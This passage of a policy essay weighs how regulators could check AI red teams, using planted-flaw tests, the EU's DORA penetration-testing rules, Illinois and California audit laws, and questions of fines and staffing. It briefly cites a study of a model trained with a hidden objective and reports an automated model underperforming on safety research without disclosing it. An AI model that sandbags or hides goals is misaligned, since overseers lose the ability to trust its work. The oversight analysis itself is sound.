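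If the team finds 14 of 20 flaws, its rate is 70 per cent, but with so few flaws the 95 per cent interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The result is good evidence against a claim that the team catches 95 per cent of such flaws, and makes it unlikely that the team catches only a third. But it does not show that the team is better than a rival that found 11, because luck could easily explain the difference. Finding 56 of 80 flaws would give the same rate but a narrower interval, from 59 to 79 per cent.

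The rate also helps to estimate how many genuine flaws the team missed. If the team found 42 genuine flaws during the same campaign, and they were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the model probably has about 60 (42 / 0.7), so the team would have missed about 18. The ends of the interval give a range of 7 to 45 missed flaws.

The number of findings alone can be a misleading measure of how thorough a red team was. Suppose one team finds 40 of the 100 flaws in one model, and another finds 16 of the 20 in a second model. The first team reports more flaws but misses 60, while the second misses four. Companies can also inflate the count by listing every variation of an attack separately.

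The inspector should plant different kinds of flaw. If the team found nine of ten flaws in the model's conversations but only five of ten in the tools connected to it, the team's search might be too narrow. The gap could also be chance, since a difference at least that large would arise about 14 per cent of the time if both sets of flaws were equally easy to find. The gap would still justify a second test focused on the tools.

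The main objection is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Engineers can plant only the weaknesses they can imagine, and a team may learn to recognise the traces left by the extra training. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, since a team that misses most of the planted flaws is unlikely to do well against flaws that nobody anticipated.

Testing a red team with a planted flaw is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. One flaw and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result shows why the inspector should give the red team the access it normally has. Planted flaws are also a good check on automated red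 teams, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research without disclosing it.

### How the EU tests financial firms

Financial regulators already supervise red teams closely. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers IT security in finance. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to use independent testers. These may be employees, provided the firm gives them sufficient resources and avoids conflicts of interest. All these firms must also confirm that they have fully addressed every weakness the tests find.

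Articles 26 and 27 add a much harder exercise for selected firms. In threat-led penetration testing, a red team imitates the criminals or spies most likely to attack the firm and breaks into the systems that it uses every day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. **Selection.** The authority starts from a list that includes systemically important banks, clearing houses and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. It can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test and can add others. Selected firms undergo a test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval.
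2. **Scope.** Within six months of being notified, the firm lists all its critical functions and explains why it wants to leave any out of the test. Its management body approves the document, and then the authority must approve it too.
3. **Testers.** An external team needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two testers with two years each, and five references. The authority can stop the firm from hiring an unqualified team. A firm can use its own staff only if the authority agrees and has verified that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. It must still bring in outsiders every third test, and the largest banks may use only outsiders.
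4. **Attack.** The testers follow at least three scenarios over at least 12 weeks and report to the authority every week. The firm's defenders don't know about the test. A small "control team" inside the firm manages it and can give the attackers a "leg-up", such as a login, if they get stuck.
5. **Reports and repairs.** The testers have four weeks to report which of their targets, or "flags", they reached and which they did not. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, testers and defenders replay it together. The firm then submits a remediation plan that gives, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.
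6. **Attestation.** The authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. The attestation gives the dates, the functions in scope, any that the team did not test, and whether the firm used its own staff. Authorities in other countries can then accept the test instead of ordering another.

The attestation certifies that the test was done properly, not that the firm is secure. A bank can receive one even if its testers reached every flag, so it has less reason to want a weak attack. An AI regulator should likewise confirm that a company's red team worked properly without declaring the company's model safe.

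### What would work for AI

Approval of the scope is the most valuable part to borrow, because none of the four duties directly corrects a search that is too narrow. Before testing begins, the AI Office could ask a company to list the model's dangerous abilities and connected tools and to justify every omission. This would be harder than it is for a bank, which can list its critical functions, because nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do. The plan should therefore set aside some time for open-ended attacks.

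Testers will work harder than usual if they know they are being tested with planted flaws. A control team of a few people inside the company could prevent this by working with the inspector to present the weakened model as an ordinary candidate for release. A close AI equivalent of the leg-up is access to a version of the model without its usual refusals.

An inspector who plants a flaw knows that there is something for the red team to find. Flags can't replace planted flaws, because a flag is a target that may be impossible to reach. A red team that misses a flag may be weak or may have met a strong defence.

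Under DORA, the firm itself checks whether its repairs work. An AI regulator should instead have the red team or an outsider repeat the attacks. DORA's procedure is also slow. If setting the scope took six months, researching likely attackers four weeks, the attacks 12 weeks, the reports ten weeks and planning repairs eight weeks, the whole procedure would take 60 weeks. AI companies replace their models faster than that. The full procedure would therefore suit an examination of the company's whole testing programme every year or two, with much shorter checks before each release.

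DORA's authorities also try to keep testing separate from enforcement. The European Commission strongly encourages them to keep officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm during that test. The AI Office could separate the roles in the same way for planted-flaw tests, so that testers would speak more freely about what they had missed.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The audits begin in January 2028, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest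 that companies consider a trial audit before then.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a company has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could use that provision to ask whether a product manager can overrule the red team. But the law guarantees access to "materials" and does not mention staff interviews, so a company might refuse to let the auditor question testers privately.

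The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the auditor might still hope for next year's contract. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still withhold trade secrets and security details. By contrast, the AI Office receives a signatory's Model Report with almost no redactions.

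California is setting up a system for AI audits without requiring any company to undergo one. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers need not hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. According to a CalMatters summary, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or punish employees who report wrongdoing, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules.

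Legislators narrowed SB 813 before passing it. The final law defines an audit as a check on the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A July draft, described by the California State Assembly, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Companies may still want audits, because if somebody sues over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit as evidence, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

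Illinois therefore requires companies to hire auditors before there is an agreed way to judge them. California plans to assess auditors but does not require companies to hire one. The two laws could complement each other if Illinois companies chose auditors that California had approved. The only compulsory audits start in 2028, although Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

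### Rewarding weak promises

An audit against a company's own framework can penalize the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to try at least ten disguises for every successful attack but tries nine, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and tries one. The auditor must report the first company's deviation but may find nothing wrong at the second. In Illinois, breaking its own framework could also cost the first company up to $1 million, so its lawyers would probably advise it to adopt the second company's vaguer wording.

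*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accepts that nobody can meaningfully audit vague commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", but it still defends the law. Technology industry groups had argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law's requirement is fairly modest, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would even though experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

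The law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise. A company's framework has to cover ten subjects, including the use of outside evaluators and the risks of models the company uses internally. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have made it harder for xAI to quietly drop its commitment on external red teams in 2025. But a company only has to address each subject, and it doesn't need an official to approve its justification for weakening a promise.

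These replies show that such audits are better than none, but companies still have an incentive to promise less. Auditors need something else to measure companies against.

### Audits that go beyond the company's promises

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and the best practice in the industry, as well as with its own policies. Auditors would define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They would also see internal records on governance and computing power, and interview staff. The proposal, published in January 2026, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much an audit can establish:

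- At level 1, the peak of practice when the proposal appeared, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

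The assurance levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. An auditor who had read the water-plant company's summaries but not its test logs could give only a low level. Conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed, which might happen within weeks. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date long before the next one.

Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Planted flaws would be useful here too, since the body could give several auditors the same weakened model and compare their results.

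*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), deals most directly with weak promises. It proposes two separate examinations, one of whether a company follows its framework and one of whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first, but government would always do the second. Officials would update the standards regularly and could never lower the level of safety required, so a company could not gain by weakening its promises below the minimum.

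At first, government examiners would do all the work. If enough capable verifiers emerged, each company would choose one for each area of risk, and the government would do a second examination. Finally, the government would assign another verifier to do the second examination, though its own examiners would keep doing some of the work. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. A large disagreement between two examinations would prompt a review, making leniency risky for verifiers.

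The objection to minimum standards is that officials may choose bad ones. If a law required a particular test, companies would train their models to pass it, and a rule against lowering standards could preserve the test after it had become useless. ARI would allow changes to technical requirements as long as the margin of safety didn't shrink, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But officials would still need a way to compare how much safety two tests provide, and experts often disagree about that.

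The more cautious FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set such standards. Verifiers under such a law could confirm that a company's claims were true, but even fully independent ones would be less able to show that the company had promised enough.

A sensible compromise would set minimum standards for how companies test and let limits on dangerous abilities develop more slowly. Experts may disagree about how much help with a cyberattack is acceptable, but they are less likely to dispute that a red team should record failed attempts, repeat an attack after the weakness is fixed, and disguise harmful requests in more than one way. The EU's Code of Practice already does part of this, since signatories follow common rules on evaluation as well as their own frameworks. The AI Office should first inspect signatories against the Code, and use the promises in their own frameworks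 only where these go further.

### Fines large enough to matter

The maximum fines differ widely. In Illinois, a company faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a provider with €20 billion in turnover. The same maximum applies to misleading answers, refused access and inadequate testing, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by hiding bad results.

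The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose a company can earn an extra €30 million by cutting its red team's time and releasing a model two weeks early. If inspectors would catch it one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed €300 million to make this unprofitable. If they would catch it half the time, the fine would only have to exceed €60 million. The Illinois fine is too small in either case, so the law has to rely mainly on publicity.

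Regulators should fine a company that falsifies a log or pressures testers. But if a company's team honestly finds only five of twenty planted flaws, the company should first have to improve the team, because a fine for low scores would encourage it to find out in advance where the flaws were. Similarly, ARI would never penalise a company just for a truthful disclosure in the reports that companies would file on their automated research.

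DORA offers a useful model for making companies hand over testing logs when they delay. Regulators can charge the technology suppliers most critical to the financial sector up to 1 per cent of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day that they refuse an inspection or withhold information. The charges can begin after a 30-day warning and last up to six months. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be nearly €550,000 a day.

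The same general limits on fines will apply to high-risk systems when their rules take effect, but for small firms the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover. A recruitment firm with €5 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €150,000 for breaking those rules.

### How many inspectors it would take

The AI Office would need roughly 18 people to check ten providers. Suppose four people spend twelve weeks a year inspecting each provider, which comes to 48 weeks of work. Preparing and scoring a planted-flaw test takes another 20 weeks, and reading four quarterly registers takes eight. That makes 76 weeks per provider, or 760 for ten, and each official is assumed to work 42 weeks a year. Eighteen people is half of the Office's 36-person evaluation unit, which also has to test models itself and respond to incidents. With a hundred providers, the same work would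 need about 180 people.

Besides funding, hiring is a difficulty, because companies can pay skilled testers far more than most governments can. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and suggests using the more flexible pay rules of an American national laboratory. It would also assign a standing team of examiners to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. To guard against capture, ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their moves to and from jobs at the companies they examine.

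According to the Illinois General Assembly, the state funds supervision by requiring large developers to share the cost of administering the law, including any shortfall from earlier years. A similar levy in the EU would let the AI Office's budget grow with the number of providers. The Office should set the levy in advance and collect it whatever its inspectors find, so that neither the Office nor the providers could gain financially from a particular result.

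If the Office remains short of staff, it should inspect a few companies thoroughly instead of sending every company a questionnaire. It could choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden fall in serious findings or a flaw that the red team missed but an external evaluator found. Every company would then have to keep its records ready, since any of them could be inspected that year.
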